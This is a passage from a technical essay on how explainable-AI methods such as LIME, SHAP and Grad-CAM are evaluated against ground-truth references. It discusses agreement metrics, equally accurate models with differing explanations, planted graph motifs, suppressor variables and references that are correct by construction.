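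*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage et al., 2021) gives good reasons for discarding magnitudes. It recommends rank correlation as the main measure because users usually see a ranked list and numbers from different explainers may not be comparable.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 datasets and found that their ranking depended on the similarity measure. Local permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in output. For logistic regression, it had the highest average rank correlation with the reference, at 0.55, compared with 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. With Euclidean or cosine similarity, LIME came first, although the references were the same. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues attribute the drop in local permutation importance to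 the fact that its values are not parts of a sum, so their sizes are not directly comparable with those in the reference. A similarity measure that uses magnitudes can therefore give an explainer a low score because it measures something different from the reference.

Discarding magnitudes also hides errors. Spieker and colleagues moved each of an explanation's top two features by the same amount and checked whether the ratio of the changes in output matched the ratio of the features' importance, within a tolerance. The ratios failed to match in 51% of cases with SHAP and 33% with LIME for the Californian house prices, and in 70% and 69% for a dataset of wine quality. These failures occurred even where the explanations ranked the features well. The test is a little unfair to SHAP, because SHAP values measure the effect of a feature's departure from its average, not the response to a fixed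 step. The failures with LIME are harder to dismiss, and a score based only on order and sign would not reflect them.

### Should the best explanation change with the input?

Rawal and colleagues also object that coefficients are the same for every input. To get a perfect score, an explainer must give the features the same order and signs for every prediction, which amounts to one global explanation of the model. They regard this as a clear violation of local contextualization.

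In a linear model, though, changing a feature by one unit has the same effect for every input. If *y* = 0.7*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂, raising *x*₁ by one unit always raises *y* by 0.7. A gradient explainer should therefore return (0.7, 0.3) for every input, and a score that rewards this is correct. An explanation of how much each feature contributed to the output should vary between inputs, because the contribution also depends on the feature's value.

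Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues derive a reference for the second question. In a logistic regression the probability *p* is not a sum of separate terms for the features, but its log odds are:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each product *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ is feature *j*'s contribution. One example is a model trained on logical AND, where the answer is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The fitted coefficients are 0.422 for each feature, with an intercept of 0.69. For the input (1, 0), the log odds are 0.69 + 0.422 + 0, which gives a probability of about 0.75. The two features have equal coefficients, but only the first contributes to this prediction. The prediction is wrong, since AND should give 0 here, but this doesn't affect the reference, which describes the model and not the task.

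The table compares the coefficients and contributions for two inputs. The last row, which is not in the paper, gives the values SHAP would produce for the log odds if the four possible inputs were equally common, so that each feature averaged 0.5.

| Quantity | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | (0.422, 0.422) | (0.422, 0.422) |
| Coefficient × value | (0.422, 0) | (0, 0.422) |
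| Coefficient × difference from the average | (0.211, −0.211) | (−0.211, 0.211) |

All three rows come from the same model, and all are correct. The complaint about local contextualization holds when someone scores an explainer of contributions against coefficients, as OpenXAI does with SHAP. This mismatch causes SHAP's low scores in that benchmark. Using the contributions as the reference fixes this, and the ground truth then satisfies local contextualization as well.

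Rawal and colleagues give a second reason for the violation, that many different explanations get the same score. This again comes from the coarseness of the metrics, and it would still happen if the reference changed with the input. For the model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, the feature contributions are (2, 5) for the input (1, 5) and (4, 5) for the input (2, 5). Their order and signs are the same, so the agreement metrics give any explanation the same score for both inputs, even though the first feature contributes twice as much for the second input.

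No formula can settle whether an explainer should report slopes or contributions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the demand for a faithful explanation leaves such choices open. Whoever designs the test has to decide how to read the explanation, which inputs to check that reading on, and how to combine the results into one score, and has to justify each choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation. A loan applicant who asks which change would help most needs slopes, while one who asks why the bank treated her worse than the average applicant needs the contributions in the last row of the table.

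### Which problems come from ground truth?

The reference and the formula can vary independently, so there are four combinations. The table shows what happens in each when the model changes.

| | Formula uses order and signs only | Formula uses magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is the same for every model | Faithful explanations lose marks if the model's order or signs depart from the reference | Faithful explanations lose marks for any departure |
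| Reference comes from the model | Faithful explanations get full marks, but so do inaccurate ones with the right order and signs | The best explanation changes whenever the reference does |

Only the top row of the table contains an objection to ground truth, and it applies only to ground truth that describes the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the answer in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. A reference for the data is the same for Models A and B, whatever formula is used to measure agreement with it. A formula that uses magnitudes lowers the faithful explainer's score further, because it also penalizes smaller departures from the reference. A reference for the model can differ between A and B. The remaining fault in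 the bottom-left cell is in the formula, and the numerical example of Rawal and colleagues falls in that cell.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built a test that belongs in the bottom-right cell. They take the reference for each prediction from the model, by removing or lowering one component of the input and recording the change in output:

*g*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *j*).

For tabular data, each of three features can take 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the intervention lowers one feature by a single step. The data could still contain the altered input, so the test does not depend on off-manifold behaviour. Because *g* describes the model, it remains valid when the model is inaccurate, whereas a test with planted features would need a nearly perfect model. One model in the experiments, a time-series classifier, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision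 and recall) of only 0.63.

One of their metrics, similarity, takes the smaller of the explanation's and the ground truth's values for each feature and adds these up, SIM = Σⱼ min(*e*ⱼ, *g*ⱼ). When both lists of values sum to one, identical lists score 1. I applied it to the four linear models of Rawal and colleagues, scaling all values to sum to one. The explanation (0.7, 0.3) scores 1 for the first model, 0.71 for (0.99, 0.01), 0.80 for (0.99, 0.98) and 0.97 for (0.02, 0.01). This comparison with a ground truth therefore distinguishes models that the agreement metrics could not.

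This method still involves a choice between slopes and contributions. Lowering a feature by one small step measures roughly its slope, which for a linear model is the same for every input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues nevertheless use this test to score SHAP with a baseline of zero, which measures the effect of the feature's whole value. A low score could again mean only that SHAP measures a different quantity. The method also relies on synthetic data. On real data, removing a feature usually means replacing it with an estimate, and the resulting input may be unlike any in the model's training data.

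## What happens when equally accurate models are scored against one reference?

Researchers have measured how much equally accurate models differ, and how this affects agreement scores, on tables, text, X-rays and graphs.

### How much explanations vary across a Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a direct measure of how much a model depends on a feature. They shuffle the feature's values between cases, so that it no longer carries information, and compare the model's error before and after:

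reliance = error with the feature shuffled / error on the original data.

A model that ignores the feature has a reliance of 1. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

Models A and B show how wide this range can be. Model A is wrong on 1% of cases. Shuffling the first feature reduces it to guessing and raises its error rate to 50%, so its reliance on that feature, the ratio of the two error rates, is 50. Model B doesn't use the first feature, so its reliance on it is 1. For the second feature, Model A's reliance is 1 and Model B's is 50.

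Experimenters usually have only a sample of the Rashomon set, so the range they observe can't be wider than the true one.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained many copies of the same neural network on each of four datasets. The copies received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept every copy whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

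| Dataset | Networks trained | Networks kept | Mean accuracy | Mean distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 20 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.032 |
| Dry Bean (16 features) | 100 | 99 | 0.89 | 0.021 |
| Breast Cancer (30 features) | 100 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Ionosphere (34 features) | 100 | 51 | 0.86 | 0.010 |

The last column is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two networks give identical probabilities and 1 when their outputs don't overlap. By this measure, the networks' outputs were almost identical. Although the tolerance was 5%, the accuracies in each set had a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

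The explanations were much less alike. Müller and colleagues ran five explainers on every network and compared the results for each pair of networks, using only cases where both predicted the same class. The differences were large and varied widely in nearly every combination of dataset and explainer when measured by the overlap of the top features, but they were small for gradient explainers on the simpler tables when measured by Euclidean distance. One likely reason is that features of nearly equal importance can swap ranks when their values barely change. Agreement metrics can therefore exaggerate small differences in magnitude between models, as well as miss large ones.

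Some of the variation came from the explainers. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, and LIME can give different answers when run twice on the same network. Müller and colleagues raised the number of samples to 300 for both methods because their software's defaults, 25 and 50, were too low for many of the networks. Even then, two KernelSHAP explanations of the same news network were on average 0.95 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.01 for LIME. The KernelSHAP results for text are therefore weak evidence of how the networks differ.

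The same experiment is also relevant to using an established explainer's output as the reference. For each network, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of explainers from most to least similar. They compared these rankings between networks using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. When similarity was measured by top-feature overlap, the correlation averaged between 0.63 and 0.67, so the explainer that best matched the reference on one network could do worse on another that was equally accurate. The true averages are probably lower, because the researchers left out pairs of networks whose correlation was not statistically significant.

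### Ten good models on each of 81 datasets

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated their data, so they knew the rule behind every answer. They varied the number of features, the correlation between features, the number of nonlinear terms and the number of interactions. Using three levels for every factor gave 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value.

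A feature's highest and lowest ranks among the ten models differed on average by about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a list of 20. Some features varied much more in rank. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another.

Wang and colleagues also scored explanations against a reference, which they obtained by running SHAP on the rule that generated the data. Both sides of the comparison therefore measured the same quantity, whereas OpenXAI scored SHAP values against coefficients. A low score in Wang's study mainly means that the model learned something other than the rule. The rank correlation with the reference was high on average but fell to about 0.5 on the worst datasets, even though the researchers used the most accurate models they could find.

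Scores tended to be low where good models' explanations disagreed. Across datasets, agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with the score against the reference. For LIME it was 0.70. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since ten different rankings can't all match one reference. Agreement between the models' predictions barely correlated with the score (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME), so a researcher who checked only whether the models made the same predictions would have had almost no warning of the low scores.

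Wang and colleagues were right to take their reference from the data, given the question they asked. They had reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, mostly in business research, and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world, for instance about why customers leave. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still mislead a reader who uses it this way. The low scores show how risky that use is, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribed the models.

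### One explainer and three versions of an X-ray network

The experiments so far used models that differed by chance or by type. Baniecki and colleagues instead deliberately made versions of one network with different explanations, and scored each version's explanations against the same masks drawn by radiologists.

They began with a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, trained to recognise 14 findings in chest X-rays. The explainer was Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer by weighting that layer's features according to how strongly they affect the output. The researchers then trained the network further on 668 X-rays with masks, adding a second term to the usual loss:

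loss = prediction error + *α* × mean squared difference between heat map and mask.

They found that *α* = 1 was enough, and this produced a version whose heat maps were drawn towards the masks. For a second version they inverted the masks, which pushed the heat maps outside the original masks. They tested all three versions on 234 other X-rays.

| Finding | Version of the network | AUC | Hit rate |
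|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Heat maps drawn inside the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Heat maps pushed outside the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened heart region) | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Heat maps drawn inside the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Heat maps pushed outside the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. The hit rate is the pointing game's score against the radiologists' masks. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the two retrained versions had the same AUC, but the same explainer's hit rate was 0.93 on one and 0.00 on the other.

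A hospital that used the hit rate to choose an explainer would adopt Grad-CAM after testing it on one version of the model and reject it after testing it on the other. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such a score measures the model and the explainer together. They make this point against Saporta and colleagues, who published the masks and argued from low scores that explanation methods are unreliable in medical imaging. The low scores might instead have come from networks that relied on the wrong parts of the image.

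It is less clear how far the networks' mechanisms changed. The added term rewards the network for producing a particular heat map. The network might do this by starting to use a different part of the image, or it might recognise the finding as before, with its weights adjusted so that Grad-CAM produces a different heat map. Baniecki and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed a network's explanations without reducing its accuracy. Covering the masked region and checking which version's accuracy fell could distinguish the two possibilities, but the experiment compared only predictive performance and heat maps.

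The hit rate fails under both readings. If the mechanism changed, a faithful explainer scored 0.00 for correctly highlighting an area outside the mask. If the mechanism stayed the same, at least one of the two contradictory heat maps was wrong, and the hit rate could not show which. A heat map that had nothing to do with the diagnosis might therefore have scored 0.93.

The large gaps are also partly due to the metric. The hit rate depends on a single point, so a small shift at the edge of a mask can turn a hit into a miss. Pushing the atelectasis heat maps outside the mask lowered the hit rate from 0.11 to 0.03, but lowered the average overlap with the mask by only 0.01, to 0.07.

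Baniecki and colleagues repeated the procedure with three types of network and four other explainers, with and without earlier training on medical images, and measured rank accuracy instead of the hit rate. The two retrained versions did not always stay equally accurate. With Integrated Gradients on one DenseNet, for example, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.61. In the five pairings where the AUCs were within 0.01, rank accuracy differed by 0.06 to 0.24. These gaps are large enough to change a ranking of explainers, but much smaller than those in the first experiment. Baniecki and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

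### Graph networks and planted shapes

Graph neural networks offer a cleaner test, because researchers can sometimes work out which rule a network must be using. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer updates the numbers attached to a node by combining them with its neighbours' numbers. After one layer a node's numbers reflect its immediate neighbours, and each further layer extends that reach by one edge.

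Researchers test graph explainers by attaching a small shape, or motif, to a random graph and letting the motif determine the answer. The motif is then the reference explanation. A typical motif is a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top. Tortorella (2025) still describes benchmarks with such motifs as the ideal way to evaluate graph explainers.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer set out the problems with this practice in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The survey *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified:

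| Pitfall | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bias term | The network predicts one class by default and looks only for evidence of the other | No explainer can find the default class's motif, because the network doesn't use it |
| Redundant evidence | Part of the motif is enough for the right answer | A faithful explainer returns only that part and loses marks |
| Trivial explanation | The nearest nodes happen to coincide with the motif | A method that never consults the network scores well |
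| Weak or mismatched network | The network is inaccurate, or its design mixes in nodes outside the motif | The explainer is blamed for the network |

*DT+GNN* (2022) illustrates the first pitfall with a graph network built from decision trees so that people can read its rules. The task was to tell graphs with houses from graphs with cycles. The network learned to recognize only houses and classed everything else as a cycle. Its explanations therefore matched the reference for houses but not for cycles.

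The third pitfall is common in the older benchmarks. According to the survey, *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat purpose-built explainers on these benchmarks. PageRank scores nodes by how they are connected and doesn't use the trained network.

Despite their paper's title, Faber and colleagues wanted to keep using ground truth. They recommended synthetic data with a known reference and designed three new benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls. No explainer they tested did well on all three.

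Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured the problem of redundant evidence. Their network classified each node as the top, a shoulder or the bottom of a house, or as belonging to no house. Given only the house around a left-shoulder node, it was nearly always correct, and it did about as well with only the house's triangle or only its square. An explainer that returned the triangle could therefore identify enough evidence for the correct answer and still score lower for omitting the rest of the house. This evidence is indirect, because a network that can classify a node from the triangle alone may still use the whole house when it is there.

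Himmelhuber and colleagues also found that a poor explanation can have a near-perfect agreement score. For top nodes, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.98, meaning that a random edge of the house had a 98% chance of ranking above a random edge outside it. A high AUC is easy to reach here because almost all edges lie outside the house. A score based on precision and recall, which is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.69. When the researchers gave the network only the six most important edges from each explanation of a top node, the network's prediction changed in 66% of cases.

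### Two rules that both give perfect accuracy

The most direct evidence comes from Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024). They trained three types of graph network on four benchmarks with planted motifs, and the best network of each type classified every graph correctly. Two types, GIN and GC, have separate trained weights in each layer. The third, GESN, applies one untrained layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, and only its final classifier is trained.

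Three of the benchmarks have a second rule that classifies the graphs perfectly. The planted shapes change the average number of edges per node, called the average degree, so a network can classify the graphs by that number without detecting the shapes. In the benchmark BA2Motif, for instance, graphs in one class contain a house, which has six edges, and graphs in the other contain a five-node cycle, which has five. In a graph of 25 nodes, the extra edge raises the average degree from 2 to 2.08.

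Fontanesi and colleagues made a second reference for this rule by marking the nodes with at least three edges, which raise the average. They then scored the same explanations against both references. The table gives AUCs for the explainer CAM, which splits the network's score for a class into one term per node. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Benchmark | Reference | GESN | GIN | GC |
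|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | Motif | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| | High-degree nodes | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| BA2Motif | Motif | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| | High-degree nodes | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GridHouse | Motif | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | High-degree nodes | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

CAM's scores against the official reference are mediocre on GESN and good on most of the other networks, but against the second reference it scores perfectly on GESN. The fourth benchmark is a control, because its classes differ in the colour of the house and the average degree doesn't reveal the class. CAM scored at least 0.99 on all three networks there.

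Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule while GIN and GC learned the motifs. The table doesn't fully support the claim about GIN and GC, since GC on BA2Motif matches the degree reference better than the motif reference. The conclusion also depends on the explainer. With Integrated Gradients, GIN on BA2grid scored 0.86 against the motif and 1.00 against the high-degree nodes, which would suggest the opposite conclusion from CAM. The researchers attribute this to the gradients, which tend to favour well-connected nodes when the input features carry no information. Using explanations to find out what a network does is also somewhat circular when the quality of explanations is in question.

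A follow-up, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024), largely avoids the circularity. It varied the number of layers and kept every configuration with an average accuracy above 90%. In these benchmarks all nodes start with the same features, so after one layer a node's numbers can depend only on how many neighbours it has (its degree). A one-layer network therefore cannot recognise a house or a grid, and if it is accurate it must be using degrees. This conclusion follows from the network's design and does not depend on any explainer's output.

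| Network on BA2grid | Layers | CAM against the motif | CAM against high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| GC | 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| GC | 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| PNA | 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| PNA | 5 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

CAM lost about 0.2 in score on the one-layer networks because it described them correctly. PNA, whose design gives it direct access to each node's degree, still used the degree rule even with five layers. On BA2Motif, two-layer GIN networks matched the degree reference better if they finished training with small weights, and the motif reference better if they finished with large ones. A network's type and depth were therefore not always enough to determine which reference applied.

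These results come from small artificial graphs and don't show how often real datasets have a second rule. They do help explain another finding in the survey, that the same explainers worked well for some graph architectures and failed for others.

Explanations can also differ for reasons unrelated to the network's rule. Cvetkovic (2026) found that GNNExplainer's output depends heavily on the model, the settings and the random seed. Fontanesi and colleagues found that GNNExplainer often scored close to random importance values, and they set its explanations aside as unreliable.

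An explainer can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the expected answer for a network that works differently. In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), researchers trained one network on clean graphs, where the motif determined the class, and another on graphs with a spurious pattern that it could use instead. A good explanation of the second network should have revealed this bias. PGExplainer gave much the same explanations for both networks, and they still closely matched the motif, so it would have scored well against the planted motif despite missing the bias.

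## Is there a ground truth worth comparing with?

The experiments so far count against references taken from the data, at least as a test of whether an explainer describes the model. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) defend such references by arguing that people usually want explanations for other purposes: to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to decide what to change in the world to get a different outcome. In each case, they argue, the reader of the explanation assumes that a feature called important is related to the outcome.

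The paper turns this assumption into a formal requirement called the statistical association property. An explainer has this property if it gives a feature non-zero importance only when the feature is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model learned to predict. A feature associated with the target can still correctly receive zero importance.

### Suppressor variables

The requirement rules out some features that make a model more accurate. Suppose that the target *z* is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it. A second quantity, *d*, is also 1 or −1 and is independent of *z*. The four combinations of *z* and *d* are equally common. The model sees two features, *x*₁ = *z* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*.

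| *z* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The second feature alone carries no information about the disease, because half the patients with each value of *x*₂ are ill. The first feature alone allows 75% accuracy, because a value of 0 is equally common among ill and healthy patients. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ cancels *d* and is always right.

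Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. The first feature is a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, and the second is the patient's sex. The disease is equally common in men and women, but the model needs the patient's sex to subtract the right normal level from the marker. A clinician who saw that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that it was a risk factor.

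Common explainers can lead to this mistake. For a patient with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the model's output is −1, and the average output is 0. If SHAP fills in hidden features from the whole dataset, its explanation is (0, −1), which attributes the entire diagnosis to the feature that carries no information about the disease. If it fills them in only from cases that match the patient on the revealed features, the explanation is (−0.5, −0.5). Revealing either feature first leaves the expected prediction at 0, so the second feature revealed gets the whole change, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half.

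*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for a more general version with normally distributed noise. Whenever the noise in the two features was correlated, gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP gave the suppressor non-zero importance. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can have the largest weight. For example, if *x*₂ recorded *d* at half its size, the perfect model would be *x*₁ − 2*x*₂.

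A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is (1, 0) in the example. The successful methods all use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

### True to the model or true to the data

Hugh Chen and colleagues put the choice in the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* For Haufe and colleagues, a correct explanation of the diagnosis includes only *x*₁. Akhavan Rahnama holds that an explanation must be truthful to the model and not to the process that generated the data. For the patient with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, multiplying the coefficients by the feature values gives the reference (0, −1), in which only *x*₂ has a nonzero value, so an explanation that fully meets one standard completely fails the other.

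Each standard suits a different purpose. A researcher looking for causes of the disease would waste time on *x*₂, but an engineer deciding which measurements the clinic can stop collecting needs to know that the model's accuracy depends on *x*₂. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can answer every question. They write that a developer may want the set of all features the model uses, while a regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions.

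They also argue against explanations that describe the model alone. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ were independent test results, one raising the probability of disease and the other lowering it. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ would then combine two pieces of evidence, whereas in the original example it removes noise. The formula is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only the formula could not tell why the model includes *x*₂.

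Suppose that women and men repay the bank's loans equally often, but women's recorded incomes are lower because of unequal pay. A third model could use sex to correct for the pay gap, just as the medical model corrects for the marker's normal level. Its decisions would then be independent of sex, unlike those of a model that used recorded income and ignored sex. A faithful explanation would give a non-zero number for sex both for this third model and for Model B, which decides by sex alone. A regulator would therefore need to know how a model used sex before treating a non-zero number as evidence of discrimination.

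Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor. If *d* changes in the world, *x*₁ and *x*₂ change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone changes the entry for *x*₂ without changing *x*₁, as many explainers do.

The association requirement can show that an explainer is unfit for discovering facts about the world, but not that it describes a model correctly. Models A and B were trained on data in which both features were strongly associated with the answer, so the requirement allows an explainer to name either feature for either model, and an explainer that confused the two models would pass.

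The requirement also applies to features one at a time. In the earlier dataset, where the answer depends on the product of two random features, each feature on its own is independent of the answer. For any value of the first, the second is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the effects cancel. An explainer with the association property would have to give both features zero importance, although nothing else affects the answer. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is univariate and leave interactions between features to future work. They also do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and say it is unclear how much importance a slightly correlated one should get.

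### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama's main argument is that a bad score doesn't show whether the explanation is at fault. If the reference comes from synthetic data, the explainer may be wrong, or the model may have learned something other than the planted rule. Akhavan Rahnama finds the same uncertainty in almost every other kind of evaluation. For example, a scorer might delete the pixels of a bird's body, which LIME had marked as important, and find that the network still predicts a bird. The scorer would count this against LIME, although the error might be in the network's response to the damaged picture. When people try to predict a model's output from an explanation and fail, the cause may be their own poor understanding of the task.

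In Akhavan Rahnama's view, only references read off interpretable models escape this problem, so that any mismatch must come from the explainer.

Besides the doubt about whether success carries over to opaque models, the paper concedes that researchers have to define the reference separately for each type of model and that how best to measure similarity is an open question.

Even within these limits, the claim is too strong, because a scorer who has no doubts about the model still has to question the reference. As SHAP's low scores in OpenXAI showed, a readable model can still supply a reference for the wrong quantity. People also disagree about the correct explanation of *x*₁ − *x*₂, the model in the suppressor example, even though it is as readable as a model can be. Haufe and colleagues conclude that simple models share this limitation with explainers, because no one can interpret either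 without knowledge of the data.

### References that are true by design

Researchers have tried to extend the advantage of readable models to more kinds of tests by building the data, the model or both so that the reference explanation must be right.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou and colleagues proposed altering an existing dataset so that a model can be accurate only by using a known feature. They reassign the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them, then add a feature that does. Suppose a researcher labels bird photographs 0 or 1 by tossing a coin and adds a small mark to every picture labelled 1. A model that ignores the mark would be right on only about half of new pictures, so a model that is right on 95% of them must be using the mark.

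This removes the main weakness of ordinary planted features, since no correlated feature can replace the mark. But accuracy proves only that the model uses the mark, and the model may use other features too. If the mark is faint, a network might compare it with the brightness of the surrounding pixels. That brightness would then be a suppressor, and a faithful explainer that highlighted it would score lower. The test also applies only to models trained on altered data, and nobody plans to use those models.

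Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the drop in the model's output when one component is removed as their reference. They built on FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of artificial birds assembled from six kinds of part, such as beaks, wings and tails. The combination of parts determines the class. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing produces an image similar to those the network was trained on.

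The new framework turns the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converts each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline. The silhouettes, the time series and a table of three features make up three kinds of data. The results below use the similarity score introduced earlier, on which 1 is a perfect match. RISE, in the last row, hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes.

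| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

No explainer came close to the reference on the silhouettes or the time series. KernelSHAP scored near zero on the time series, plausibly because it treated each point in time as a separate feature and the series had up to 1,251 points. Gradients were almost guaranteed to succeed on the tabular data, because the reference there is roughly a slope.

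Even when the reference is correct by construction, the ranking of explainers also depends on the metric. LIME had the lowest similarity on the silhouettes but the best score, 0.93, on a version of AUC that measures whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. Gradients scored 0.50 on it, no better than chance. LIME first divides the picture into regions, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but it distributed importance badly among the bird's parts.

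A third approach replaces the trained model with a formula. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, introduced an explainer that groups pixels of similar colour into regions and calculates SHAP values for the regions, splitting the most important ones further. They wanted to compare its explanations with outlines of the objects in 574 photographs, but recognised that a real network might rely on only part of an object or on something else in the picture. In one experiment they therefore used an ideal model. If *G* is the set of pixels in the object and *S* the set of pixels left visible, the model's output is

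*ν*(*S*) = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|,

the share of the object that is visible.

Revealing a pixel of the object raises the output by 1/|*G*|, no matter which other pixels are visible, and revealing a background pixel never changes it. A pixel's SHAP value therefore equals the drop in output from removing it, so the choice between definitions, which was a problem in the earlier tests, no longer matters. With 100, 500 or 1,000 runs of the model per picture, the new explainer did better on all four of the paper's metrics than a standard version of SHAP that divides the picture into rectangles.

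The ideal model makes the reference correct, but its important pixels always form an object, so a program that outlined objects without running the model could still get a perfect score. An explainer that follows the edges of coloured regions has a similar advantage. Repeating the experiment with *G* set to the background in half the photographs would show how much of an explainer's success came from the model's output.

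Rashid and colleagues also score explanations of real networks against the same outlines. They argue that a mismatch between the outline and what the network uses should not bias the comparison, because every explainer is tested under the same conditions. This does not follow, because the mismatch lowers the score of a faithful explainer but not the score of one that outlines objects whatever the network uses.

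A fourth approach uses a neural network that reveals which features it selects. Camburu (2020), in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, examined networks with a selector that picks some words from a text and a predictor that sees only those words. These networks are far more complex than a logistic regression, but the selected words can be an incomplete reference because the selector and predictor can learn to use one word as a code for a phrase. In Camburu's example, the selector passes on only "very" when a review contains "very good", and the predictor has learned to give "very" the most positive score. The reference then omits "good", even though that word was essential.

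A researcher can check for this by running the whole network again on the selected words alone and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. In the example it changes, because a review consisting only of "very" contains no phrase the selector recognises and gets a neutral score. Camburu recommends this check before using such a network to test explainers. The check cannot show that every selected word was needed. Showing that might require testing every subset of the selected words.

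### Needing the answer in advance

A reference for a single prediction of a given model has to identify which features produced that prediction, which is exactly what an explainer is for. Akhavan Rahnama asks why, if we can extract this information from a black-box model, we call it a black box or need explanations at all. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the same point about explanations in general and call it a chicken-and-egg problem. If a true explanation of the model were available, it would already be a good explanation, and nobody would need to evaluate others.

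Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give the same formula for their reference and for perturbation explainers, so an explainer that removed one component at a time in the same way would get a perfect score by definition. Their reference is more trustworthy than an ordinary perturbation explanation only because the synthetic data allow components to be removed cleanly.

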